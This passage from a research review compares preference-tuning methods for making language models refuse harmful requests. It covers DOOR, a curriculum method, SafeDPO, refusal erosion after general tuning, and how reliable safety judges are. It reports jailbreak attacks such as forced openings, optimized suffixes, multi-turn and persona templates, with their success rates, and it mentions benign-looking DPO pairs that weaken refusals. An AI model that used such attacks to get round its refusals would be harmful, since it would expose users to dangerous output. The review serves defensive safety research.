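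The harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, which each have only a few hundred basic requests. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3-8B. Representation rerouting is a rival defence from 2024 that trains a model to divert the internal activations associated with harmful output.

| Training | Forced opening | Optimized suffix | Evolved templates | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
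| None (released model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

DOOR beat DPO on every attack, by the widest margin on forced openings. Most of that margin comes from the recovery examples, since SFT on those alone reached an ASR of 7.1%. The loss term for harmful text seems to matter more for suffixes and templates, where it lowered the ASR by another four or five points. Zhao and colleagues also found that partly harmful openings in the training data made DPO itself more robust, so some of DOOR's advantage comes from its data rather than its new loss.

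None of these methods did much against multi-turn attacks on Llama. The team suggests this is because the refusal data contained no long conversations. On Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR did lower the multi-turn ASR from 55.4% to 34.7%, while DOOR had almost no effect. Representation rerouting was far better than any of them on Llama except against forced openings, so the choice of method depends on which attacks a developer expects.

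Zhao and colleagues measured over-refusal too, but the results are hard to use. They report that Llama-3-8B refused 40.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts before any extra training, 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR. These rates are surprisingly high compared with the 10.8% that Guan and colleagues found for the similar Llama-3.1-8B. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts alongside its 250 harmless ones, so a model that refused only the unsafe ones would refuse 44% of the whole set. If the calculation included the unsafe prompts by mistake, the figures are a poor measure of over-refusal.

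The token-by-token measurements fit the gradient analysis. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while SFT with recovery examples had a more even effect. DPO made the harmful answer less likely, but after a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model was less likely to refuse than the released model.

### Training on easy pairs first

Staged-Competence, a two-phase curriculum method from Kumar and colleagues, trains the model on easy preference pairs before hard ones. It does not change the DPO loss.

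The first phase ranks every pair by how close the untrained model already is to the safe response. The model answers the prompt, and a small separate network turns that answer $\hat{y}$ and the two responses in the pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The score is

$$\cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y_l})$$

where $e$ is an embedding and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the harmful one, the score is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.9, the score is −0.5 and the pair is hard. The ranking depends on the model, so a pair can be easy for one and hard for another.

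In the second phase, the model trains in three stages, first on the easiest third of the pairs, then the middle third, then the hardest. Within each stage, it starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. About half of the stage's pairs are available after a quarter of the steps, and all of them by the end. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

Updating the reference model at the start of a stage makes it identical to the model being trained, so every margin returns to zero and the fading weight to 0.5. The loss then holds the model close to where the last stage ended rather than to its original starting point. In Kumar and colleagues' training curves, the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses jumped at each change of stage and ended about 2.5 times as wide as with standard DPO.

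The researchers started from three models stripped of their safety training, which is an unusual starting point, and trained them on about 7,400 pairs, each filtered to contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. Both methods took the same number of training steps on two of the models, but the curriculum took fewer on Yi. The attacks included forcing the opening words of the response, adding optimized suffixes to the prompt, and three methods that adapt to each model as they run. The unfamiliar prompts were plain harmful requests from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. Results are averages over three training runs.

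| Model | ASR, standard DPO | ASR, curriculum | Harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts, standard DPO | Harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.6% | 22.7% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 31.2% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 30.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 2.6% |
| Average | 37.4% | 20.9% | 23.5% | 9.9% |

The improvement is large for a method that needs no new data. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed close to zero, and scores on a general-knowledge test fell by one to three points. But ASRs remain high. On Qwen3-8B, the three adaptive attacks succeeded about 40% of the time on average, compared with about 49% after standard DPO. Each attack covered only 40 harmful behaviours, and at least one had a limited search budget, so an attacker who searched longer would probably succeed more often.

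Kumar and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. On the unfamiliar prompts, the growing pool alone lowered the harmful response rate by an average of 9.7 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method. Training in three stages, with a new reference model for each stage but random order within it, lowered the rate by about 4.5 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from the growing pool. But a growing pool also repeats the easy pairs more often than the hard ones, and none of the methods they compared used such a pool with a random ranking. The repetition may help, and the difficulty score may not matter much.

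### Less data, and more of it

The curriculum also needed less data to match standard DPO. With 75% of the pairs, it matched or beat standard DPO on the full set for all three collections of unfamiliar prompts, on both models tested. In single training runs, the average harmful response rate after full-data DPO was 23.6% for LLaMA-3-8B and 32.9% for Qwen3-8B, more than twice the rate after the curriculum. With 50% of the pairs, the curriculum still did better than full-data DPO on LLaMA-3-8B but worse on Qwen3-8B.

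Standard DPO produced less safe models when trained on a larger dataset. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, using about four-fifths of them for training. After standard DPO, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful responses to 72.2% of the unfamiliar prompts and Qwen3-8B to 58.5%, far more than with the smaller set. The curriculum lowered these rates to 65.6% and 23.2%. The BeaverTails pairs covered only 4,617 prompts, and the trained models ranked only about 63% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with almost 90% for the smaller set, so the labels were probably noisy. As with Guan and colleagues' filtered pairs, the smaller, cleaner dataset gave better results than the larger one.

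The method may help less when a developer starts from a released chat model. When Kumar and colleagues used the original versions of the three models, harmful response rates after standard DPO were already between 0% and 6.7%, and the curriculum reduced them only slightly. Those tests used plain requests, so they don't show how much the curriculum would help a released model resist jailbreaks.

### Suppression later in the response

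Kumar and colleagues checked whether their training affected more than the first few words of a response. They took 200 unsafe responses from held-out pairs and measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it. Between positions 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered it by an average of 3.3 per token across the three models, and the curriculum lowered it by 9.0.

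This supports their claim that the curriculum reaches deeper, but it also shows that standard DPO isn't as shallow as the name suggests. A drop of 3.3 well past the opening makes a token there about 27 times less likely. Yet forced openings of 20 tokens succeeded on 34% to 60% of requests after standard DPO. Making one harmful answer unlikely doesn't stop the model from continuing with a different one, so depth measured this way is only a rough guide to robustness. The curriculum lowered this success rate to between 15% and 29%, a clear improvement but well short of what Zhao and colleagues got from recovery examples on other models.

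### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from pairs that people compared for helpfulness and add a safe or unsafe label for each response. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It also changes the loss for pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, from $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m - \Delta)$$

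where Δ is a positive number, so training keeps pushing the two apart for longer. With $\beta m = 1.5$, the weight in ordinary DPO is 0.18, but with Δ = 10 it is still almost 1. In tests on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, about 97% of responses were harmless according to a cost model. On XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, all of them were, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF and 81.5% for DPO trained on harmlessness labels. Over-refusal was 12.4%, against 3.2% and 4%.

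The swap matters more than Δ. Safety was already high with Δ = 0 and changed little up to Δ = 20, which suggests that the fading weight isn't always a serious problem, at least for plain requests. SafeDPO also reports a test that removed every pair with an unsafe preferred response, after which only 26.5% of the responses to XSTest's unsafe prompts were harmless. With Δ = 0, SafeDPO differs from that filter only in keeping the swapped pairs. In those pairs, the unsafe response was more helpful, so they probably teach the model the most about when to refuse. The training set had about 27,000 entries, above the modest range, and these tests didn't include jailbreaks.

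### Alignment-Weighted DPO

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) suspected that refusals rely on shallow cues. When they disabled the attention heads (small components of the network) that best predicted correct reasoning in Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but it still responded safely to 99.6% of plain harmful requests. They therefore trained models to reason about why a request is harmful before answering, first with SFT and then with a modified DPO. A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately. The loss is $w_r \mathcal{L}_r + w_a \mathcal{L}_a$, where $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$ are the DPO losses for the reasoning and the answer, and the weights are proportional to the score differences between the chosen and rejected responses. If the responses differ by 1 point in their reasoning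 and 3 in their answers, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. On SORRY-Bench requests in many rewordings, encodings and languages, the modified DPO lowered the average ASR from 5.4% after SFT to 0.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 6.6% to 0.9% on Mistral 7B.

Plain DPO reached 1.0% and 3.8% in the same table, but it used different pairs and started from a model without reasoning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the weighted loss. Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and found the weighted loss better on both safety and general knowledge. The gain from weighting is probably small, since the reasoning and the answer disagreed in only about 15% of the failures that motivated it. The results also depended on which model generated the pairs. When Llama 2 7B generated them instead of the model being trained, the ASR was 1.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.1% on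 Mistral, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that self-generated pairs work best.

### Which methods need extra labels

Most of these methods can use ordinary safety pairs, but some need additional labels, data or models:

| Method | Extra labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | None | Harmless examples |
| DOOR | None | Harmless examples |
| W-DOOR | None | Harmless examples and a model already trained with DPO |
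| Curriculum | None | One response per prompt from the untrained model, and a small embedding network |
| SafeDPO | Safe or unsafe, for each response | None |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | Harmfulness scores for the reasoning, the answer and the whole response | A model trained to reason about safety |

"None" applies only if the developer already knows which response in each pair is safe and which is harmful. With a public dataset, finding this out often requires a judge model, as it did for Kumar and colleagues. SafeDPO needs the same labels but makes better use of them, because it keeps the pairs where the safe response lost the comparison and swaps the two responses. If a developer has already filtered the data so that every chosen response is safe and every rejected one is unsafe, SafeDPO has nothing to swap or drop and differs from standard DPO only in Δ.

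## What general preference tuning does to refusals

Unlike safety DPO, most preference tuning uses pairs of responses to ordinary requests rather than harmful ones. Developers usually apply this general tuning to a model that learned to refuse during SFT. Its pairs seldom reward a refusal, so the model can start to refuse harmful requests less often as a side effect of becoming more helpful.

Refusal erosion measures this loss. It is the refusal rate before a training stage minus the refusal rate after it:

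$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

If DPO lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 60%, its erosion is 30 points. A model that refused 60% both before and after DPO has zero erosion, even though both models end at the same rate.

### Six copies of one small model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured erosion in a controlled experiment. The three researchers, from EPFL and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, wanted to know whether the last text in a model's pretraining affects how the model reacts to later training. They started from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, as it stood after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. (The full run has about 4 trillion.) They made six copies and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source:

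- generic web text
- web text selected with a different filter
- writing about values and how AI models should behave
- safety text, in which harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers come with critiques or revisions
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

Each copy then went through the same training, which was SFT on 100,000 instruction examples, including some refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs labeled by an AI judge. The team used three random seeds and counted refusals with a keyword rule, which agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of responses. The test prompts were plain harmful requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe part of XSTest.

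After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%, averaged over the three test sets. They also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. DPO then widened the difference between them. The table shows erosion in percentage points for these two models and for one with no extra pretraining text. The DPO pairs in the last two columns came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

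| Test set | UltraFeedback, no extra text | UltraFeedback, web text | UltraFeedback, safety text | Chatbot Arena, web text | Chatbot Arena, safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

After preference tuning on UltraFeedback, the web-text model's average refusal rate fell from 89.5% to about 57%, a loss of more than a third of its refusals. The safety-text model lost more than a quarter. The losses also differed widely between test sets. The web-text model's refusal rate fell 12 points on AdvBench and 52 points on XSTest, so testing it only on AdvBench would have missed the larger drop.

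Training on Chatbot Arena eroded refusals much less than training on UltraFeedback, but the shorter training could explain most of the difference. The Chatbot Arena run had only about 20,000 pairs and 160 updates, compared with 469 updates for UltraFeedback, so it had about a third of the training and slightly under a third of the erosion. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on human votes erodes refusals less than training on AI ratings. With UltraFeedback, cutting the learning rate by 60% also made both models lose fewer refusals, and the safety-text model still lost fewer than the web-text model.

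Both datasets are larger than a modest budget allows. If erosion grew in proportion to the number of updates, the web-text model would lose only two or three points after training on 5,000 pairs. But the choice of pairs also matters. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, about 12 updates on 370 badly chosen pairs removed up to 41 points. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (ICML 2026), showed that even very small sets of harmless-looking preference pairs can weaken refusals.

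### Refusals lost while learning arithmetic

Lu and colleagues found similar erosion after training that had nothing to do with helpfulness, so the preference for helpful answers may not be the cause. After SFT, they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the web-text and safety-text models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They used 4,000 problems and rewarded only correct answers.

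Both models reached about 59% accuracy on the task, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model. On a second task, which involved combining given numbers to reach a target, both reached about 40% accuracy, and refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

No example in either task favours answering a harmful request over refusing it. At least some of the weakening in refusals therefore seems to be forgetting, in which a model loses a behaviour that its new training doesn't reinforce. SFT on harmless data can weaken refusals in the same way. If forgetting is part of the cause, removing the most eager answers from a preference dataset would only partly solve the problem, and a developer would also need to include some refusals.

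Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's responses more harmful. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on several tasks with checkable answers, using several base models and sizes. It found no significant change in how harmful the responses were, while SFT made them significantly more harmful. This doesn't rule out a small effect, but a large increase in harmfulness in most of the models would probably have shown up.

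The two studies measured different things. A model can stop refusing without giving usable help, particularly if it is weak. Lu and colleagues ran a harm classifier on their own models' responses and found at most a weak difference between the web-text and safety-text models, even though one refused clearly more often. Their refusal figures therefore probably overstate how much harmful help the models started to give.

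### How the last pretraining text protects refusals

The safety text helped much more when it came last. Lu and colleagues trained two further models on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. Erosion after DPO was 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest when the safety text came last, compared with 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 when it came first. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text cancelled most of its benefit.

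The protection doesn't seem to come from the wording of refusals. The writing about values contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, but it gave little consistent protection. The mathematical text and the second kind of web text also gave little consistent protection. The synthetic educational text, however, protected refusals well on XSTest, and its average refusal rate after DPO was not significantly different from that of the safety-text model. Three seeds are too few to show that the two texts are equally good, but the result makes it harder to attribute the protection to safety content alone.

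Lu and colleagues didn't find a mechanism, but they ruled out the simplest explanation, that DPO barely changed the safety-text model, because the weights of the two models moved by almost exactly the same amount. The pattern also held for Pythia-1B, another small model, where average erosion was 25.3 points for the version trained on web text and 10.5 for the version trained on safety text.

The protection faded as the safety text became a smaller share of the model's pretraining. The next table shows how much less refusal the safety-text model lost than the web-text model when the team added the same 500 million tokens at later points. (The first figure is slightly higher than in the main results because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.)

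| Earlier pretraining | Extra text as a share of it | Points of refusal saved |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle result varied so much between seeds that it could easily be zero. At the early starting point, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect but 5 million had almost none, which also suggests that the share matters. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, a 1% share would be 40 billion tokens, about 180 times as much distinct safety text as Lu and colleagues had.

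The protection had drawbacks on OLMo, where the safety-text model refused more harmless prompts that look harmful and averaged 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability. On Pythia, over-refusal was the same for both models. Developers with a small budget can't choose a released model's pretraining data, but they need to measure refusals again after preference tuning, because it can lower refusals by quite different amounts in two models that had the same refusal rate after SFT.

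### A fully pretrained model kept more of its refusals

The losses of 24 to 38 points come from models trained on little more than 1% of the text used for the finished OLMo 2 1B. After DPO, the web-text and safety-text models scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, which is what guessing would give.

With the 4-trillion-token starting point, the web-text model refused much more often after the same SFT and DPO. It refused 99.7% of the AdvBench requests, 70.9% of those from BeaverTails and 84.7% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, an average of about 85%, compared with about 57% for the immature version. Even if this model had refused every request after SFT, DPO could have lowered its average by only about 15 points. Refusals may be more robust in a model that has learned more, or the same DPO may change a mature model less.

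The experiment is good evidence that general preference tuning can erode refusals, but its headline figures are a poor predictor for a typical released model. It also covers only models with a billion parameters and large preference sets, and it tested them with plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

### Safety scores in full pipelines

Evidence on larger models comes from developers who publish safety scores after each training stage. The table below adds three models to the four already shown from Lambert and colleagues and *Olmo 3*. Its last two columns show by how many points each later stage changed the average safety score.

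| Model | Score after SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 93.1 | −5.9 | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 94.4 | −5.4 | −0.7 |
| Tülu 3, 405B | 87.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 89.5 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32B | 92.1 | −3.2 | +0.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 65.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 64.8 | +0.5 | +3.5 |

DPO lowered the score in four of the seven models, by at most six points, and reinforcement learning lowered it in three. The two Think models improved at both stages, but they started far below the others and so had fewer refusals to lose.

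These pipelines aren't pure cases of general preference tuning, because each one's preference data included some safety prompts. These made up about 15% of the prompts for Tülu 3, 10% for Olmo 3 Instruct and 6% for Olmo 3 Think. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in an older pipeline, for OLMo 2 1B, no source of preference data has a safety label, though some pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT.

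A preference pair built from a safety prompt may not be useful for safety training. For Tülu 3, a judge model rated competing responses, as in UltraFeedback. For Olmo 3, many pairs combined a strong model's response with a weak model's. Either procedure can produce a pair with two refusals, or a pair in which the harmful answer is better written. This may be why the Tülu 3 scores fell even though the data contained tens of thousands of safety prompts.

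### Jailbreaks and harmless prompts in Olmo 3

Scores on some individual tests also changed much more than the average, and in opposite directions. The table shows these scores for the two Olmo 3 Instruct models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Instruct, 7B | Instruct, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe responses to plain requests | 87.7 → 94.3 → 94.9 | 90.5 → 93.9 → 96.0 |
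| Persona templates, refusals | 90.0 → 82.9 → 75.2 | 93.6 → 84.9 → 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak, refusals of harmful prompts | 80.9 → 72.5 → 69.1 | 83.5 → 51.5 → 60.5 |
| StrongReject, safety under 37 jailbreak techniques | 93.5 → 89.2 → 88.1 | 95.5 → 89.3 → 91.7 |
| WildJailbreak, answers to harmless prompts | 88.1 → 96.4 → 98.0 | 86.9 → 99.6 → 98.8 |

After DPO, both models responded more safely to plain harmful requests but refused fewer jailbreaks. The 32B model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell by 32 points. Its average safety score fell by only 3.2 points, partly because the average also includes harmless WildJailbreak prompts, on which the model improved by almost 13 points.

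Some of that drop in refusals was probably an improvement. After SFT, the 32B model declined 13% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, and after DPO it declined almost none. The SFT model may have been reacting to jailbreak-style phrasing whether or not the request was harmful. If so, DPO weakened that reaction, which removed some justified refusals along with the mistaken ones.

The 32-point drop on WildJailbreak also overstates the increase in harmful help, because the benchmark counts refusals, and a response that neither refuses nor helps still lowers the score. On StrongReject, which rates how harmful the response is, the 32B model lost about six points, which is a real but much smaller loss of robustness.

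One possible cause is the source of the chosen responses. In many of the pairs that matched a strong model with a weak one, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B with its reasoning turned off. In the Olmo team's tests, that model refused only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. The DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct included 12,431 prompts from WildJailbreak, so many of the chosen responses may have complied with a jailbreak. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the results on plain requests, since Qwen3 32B scored only 77.3 on HarmBench and the Olmo models' scores there still went up.

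Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect. It restored some of the 32B Instruct model's refusals on WildJailbreak but further reduced the 7B model's. Extending reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300 produced the biggest change. Its average safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, and its refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. The share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

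The training data for that run covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, but had no safety category. The result is nearly the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found with arithmetic. The chat data may be the reason, because a judge model scored those responses and could have rewarded some refusals. A longer run might also have made the model better at reasoning about what the user is asking for.

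*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline with a different order of stages, in which open models from Switzerland go through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. The 8B model has a further stage based on a published charter of values. The team released the models from the separate stages, so others can test how many refusals each stage adds or removes, including under jailbreaks. These tests could also help show whether running DPO after reinforcement learning affects refusals.

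Older results made general DPO look better for safety, partly because they measured toxic text rather than refusals. On a test about demographic groups in *OLMo* (2024), the first Olmo model wrote toxic text in 14.4% of cases after SFT and 1.7% after DPO. This is an improvement, but a model can write less toxic text and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Two cases where refusals seemed to survive

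*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the effects of safety training can last through later helpfulness tuning in agents, models that carry out tasks over several steps. Its DPO data consisted of complete task attempts by other models, which evaluator models scored for safety and helpfulness. The finding may not apply to refusals in chat, because an agent's safety depends on its actions as well as its refusals.

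In the other case, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PKU-SafeRLHF examples translated into Hausa, a major West African language, first with SFT and then with DPO (*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, October 2026). They used either 3,000 human-corrected translations or those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. Because this is safety DPO, it doesn't directly test general preference tuning, but it does test whether refusals survive a DPO stage after SFT.

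A Gemini model judged the responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The quality score averages the judge's ratings of responses to harmful prompts, with 1 for high quality, 0.5 for medium and 0 for low.

| Training | Refusal rate | False refusals | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.405 | 0.238 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.023 |
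| SFT, 10,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.036 |

DPO kept the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 1.000 and cut the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 0.405 or 0.245 to 0.110, but many of the responses counted as refusals may not be refusals. The judge only had to decide whether a response was safe, so nonsense counted as a refusal, and the judge rated 94–95% of the responses to harmful prompts as low quality. In one published example, a user asks how to steal candles from a shop, and both the DPO models and the released model ramble about the shop without declining.

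Lemofouet and colleagues likewise attribute the released model's perfect refusal rate to its poor Hausa. They credit DPO with making the model more precise about when to refuse. However, the DPO models resemble the released model on every measure in the study, including helpfulness on harmless prompts, and they also sometimes answer in Chinese. DPO may have undone most of what SFT taught, returning false refusals to their original level. The results would look much the same if the SFT weights had been left out of the DPO models by mistake.

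The extra 7,000 pairs clearly improved SFT but made almost no difference to DPO. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, those pairs compare two safe responses of different quality, so they contain little information about when to refuse. SFT on the chosen responses could still improve the model's Hausa.

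## How far the measurements can be compared

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers used similar models, attacks and judges, because measurement problems are common. Most are less obvious than the one in the Hausa experiment, where the judge counted nonsense as a refusal, so even rambling models got a perfect refusal rate.

The table compares four studies of preference tuning with a May 2026 study that tested its models more thoroughly against attacks. In that study, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning models on responses the models wrote during training. At each token, the training moved the model's prediction towards that of a frozen copy, which was given an extra instruction to refuse harmful prompts or to help with harmless ones. This isn't preference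 tuning, but their method of counting repeated attacks applies to any defence.

| | Guan and colleagues, data curve | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Released Qwen2.5-1.5B | Released Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, 7B to 72B | Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi, 8B to 9B, stripped of refusals | OLMo 2 1B, partly pretrained, then SFT | Released Qwen3 and R1-Distill, 0.6B to 8B |
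| Data | 100 to 63,094 pairs | Up to 2,153 to 6,410 pairs, depending on the model | About 7,400 pairs | 60,000 general pairs | 40,000 prompts, no pairs |
| Updates | 2 to 490 | One per 8 pairs (small models) or 64 pairs (large models) in each pass | About 1,150 | 469 | About 1,900 |
| Attacks | One fixed template | Nine fixed styles absent from training | Forced openings, transferred suffixes, three adapted attacks | None | Fixed templates, forced openings, persuasion, adapted rewriting |
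| Judge | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-Guard-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Keyword rule | Llama Guard on the standard tests |
| Training seeds | Three at 100 and 200 pairs, otherwise one | Not given in the main text | Three | Three | One |
| Over-refusal test | XSTest, full datasets only | OR-Bench | XSTest | OR-Bench | XSTest and harmless WildJailbreak prompts |

### What 2,000 pairs amounts to

One pass over 2,000 pairs takes 250 updates with the batch size of 8 that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used for their small models, and eight updates with the batch size of 256 that Guan and colleagues used. Guan's team made two passes, for 16 updates in all. Kumar's team made five passes in batches of 32, which would come to about 310 updates for the same number of pairs.

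Three of the four Barcelona models made most of their gains within 2,000 pairs, whereas Guan's curve was still falling steeply at that point. These results may be compatible, because Guan's models received fewer updates, which could have held them back.

Counting updates doesn't make the studies comparable either, because updates differ in size. Guan's learning rate was 500 times what the Barcelona team used for its small models. Part of that difference is expected because Guan's team trained adapters, which usually use higher rates. The preference pairs also differ in quality, and many of Guan's original pairs contain two harmful responses.

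### Released models and stripped models

Guan and colleagues started from released models that already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, with an ASR between 0.3% and 6.1% without a jailbreak, so their experiments measure how much additional pairs can strengthen existing refusals. Kumar and colleagues started from stripped models, which gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of plain requests, so their experiments measure how much refusal the pairs can create.

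The size of an improvement depends heavily on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original attack success rate (ASR). Standard DPO lowered the ASR of forced openings on Kumar's LLaMA-3-8B from 88.2% to 41.6%, a fall of 47 points. In Guan's experiment, the filtered pairs lowered the template's ASR from 34.9% to 0.3%, a fall of 35 points. Kumar's reduction is larger in points, but it removed only about half of the successful attacks, while Guan's removed 99%. Neither figure shows which dataset was better.

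A stripped model also differs from a raw pretrained one in that it can still follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it may still recognize the harmful requests it no longer refuses. So Kumar's results don't show how many pairs it takes to make a pretrained model safe. Li, Yu and colleagues came closer to testing this with a base model tuned only on ordinary instructions, but they used SFT rather than preference tuning.

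### How often the judges are wrong

Four of the studies checked their automatic labels:

| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Llama-Guard-3-8B with human raters | 77.67% |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Human raters with one another | 75.48% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with two researchers' agreed labels | 93.0% |
| Guan and colleagues | Older rubric with one researcher's labels | 90.5% |
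| Guan and colleagues | Newer rubric with the same labels | 98.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | Keyword rule with a trained classifier | 97–99% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the judges, because some responses are much harder to label than others. The Barcelona raters labelled responses from ten models to 1,000 requests, and they sometimes doubted that a request was harmful. The 77.67% excludes responses that a rater marked as uncertain. Guan's sample came from two jailbreak templates, and the newer rubric has specific rules for role-play transcripts. Lu's figure compares two automatic ways of detecting a refusal, so it doesn't measure whether the other responses were harmful.

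Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues point out that Llama Guard agreed with the raters more often than the raters agreed with one another. But three people labelled each response. If the 75.48% agreement among raters is the share of responses on which all three agreed, then any two raters agreed about 84% of the time on average, and Llama Guard did worse than a typical rater.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal, even when the responses are the same. Kumar's team tried four judges on one sample of 200, and their agreement with the human labels ranged from 82.0% to 93.0%. An earlier version of Llama Guard scored 84.5%.

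Even a fairly accurate judge can be badly misleading when the true ASR is low. If $a$ is the true ASR, $f_n$ the share of harmful responses that the judge misses and $f_p$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{measured ASR} = a(1 - f_n) + (1 - a)f_p$$

On Guan's sample of 624 responses, the older rubric flagged 11.2% of the safe responses and missed 8.2% of the harmful ones. The newer rubric flagged 2.3% and missed 0.8%. If the true ASR were 1%, the older rubric would give a measured ASR of about 12% (0.01 × 0.918 + 0.99 × 0.112), and the newer one about 3%.

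| True ASR | Measured, older rubric | Measured, newer rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 50.8% |

A measured attack success rate of 12% could mean a true rate of 1% with the older rubric and 10% with the newer one. At a measured rate of 50%, the choice of rubric hardly matters. Safety tuning lowers the rate into the range where judges are least reliable, which makes the strongest defences the hardest to compare.

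The judge's error rates aren't constant, however. Guan's team measured them on responses from untuned models. With the newer rubric, some tuned models had a measured ASR of 0.0% or 0.3%, which would be unlikely if the judge always flagged 2.3% of safe responses. It probably makes fewer mistakes when a model refuses, because a short refusal is easy to label.

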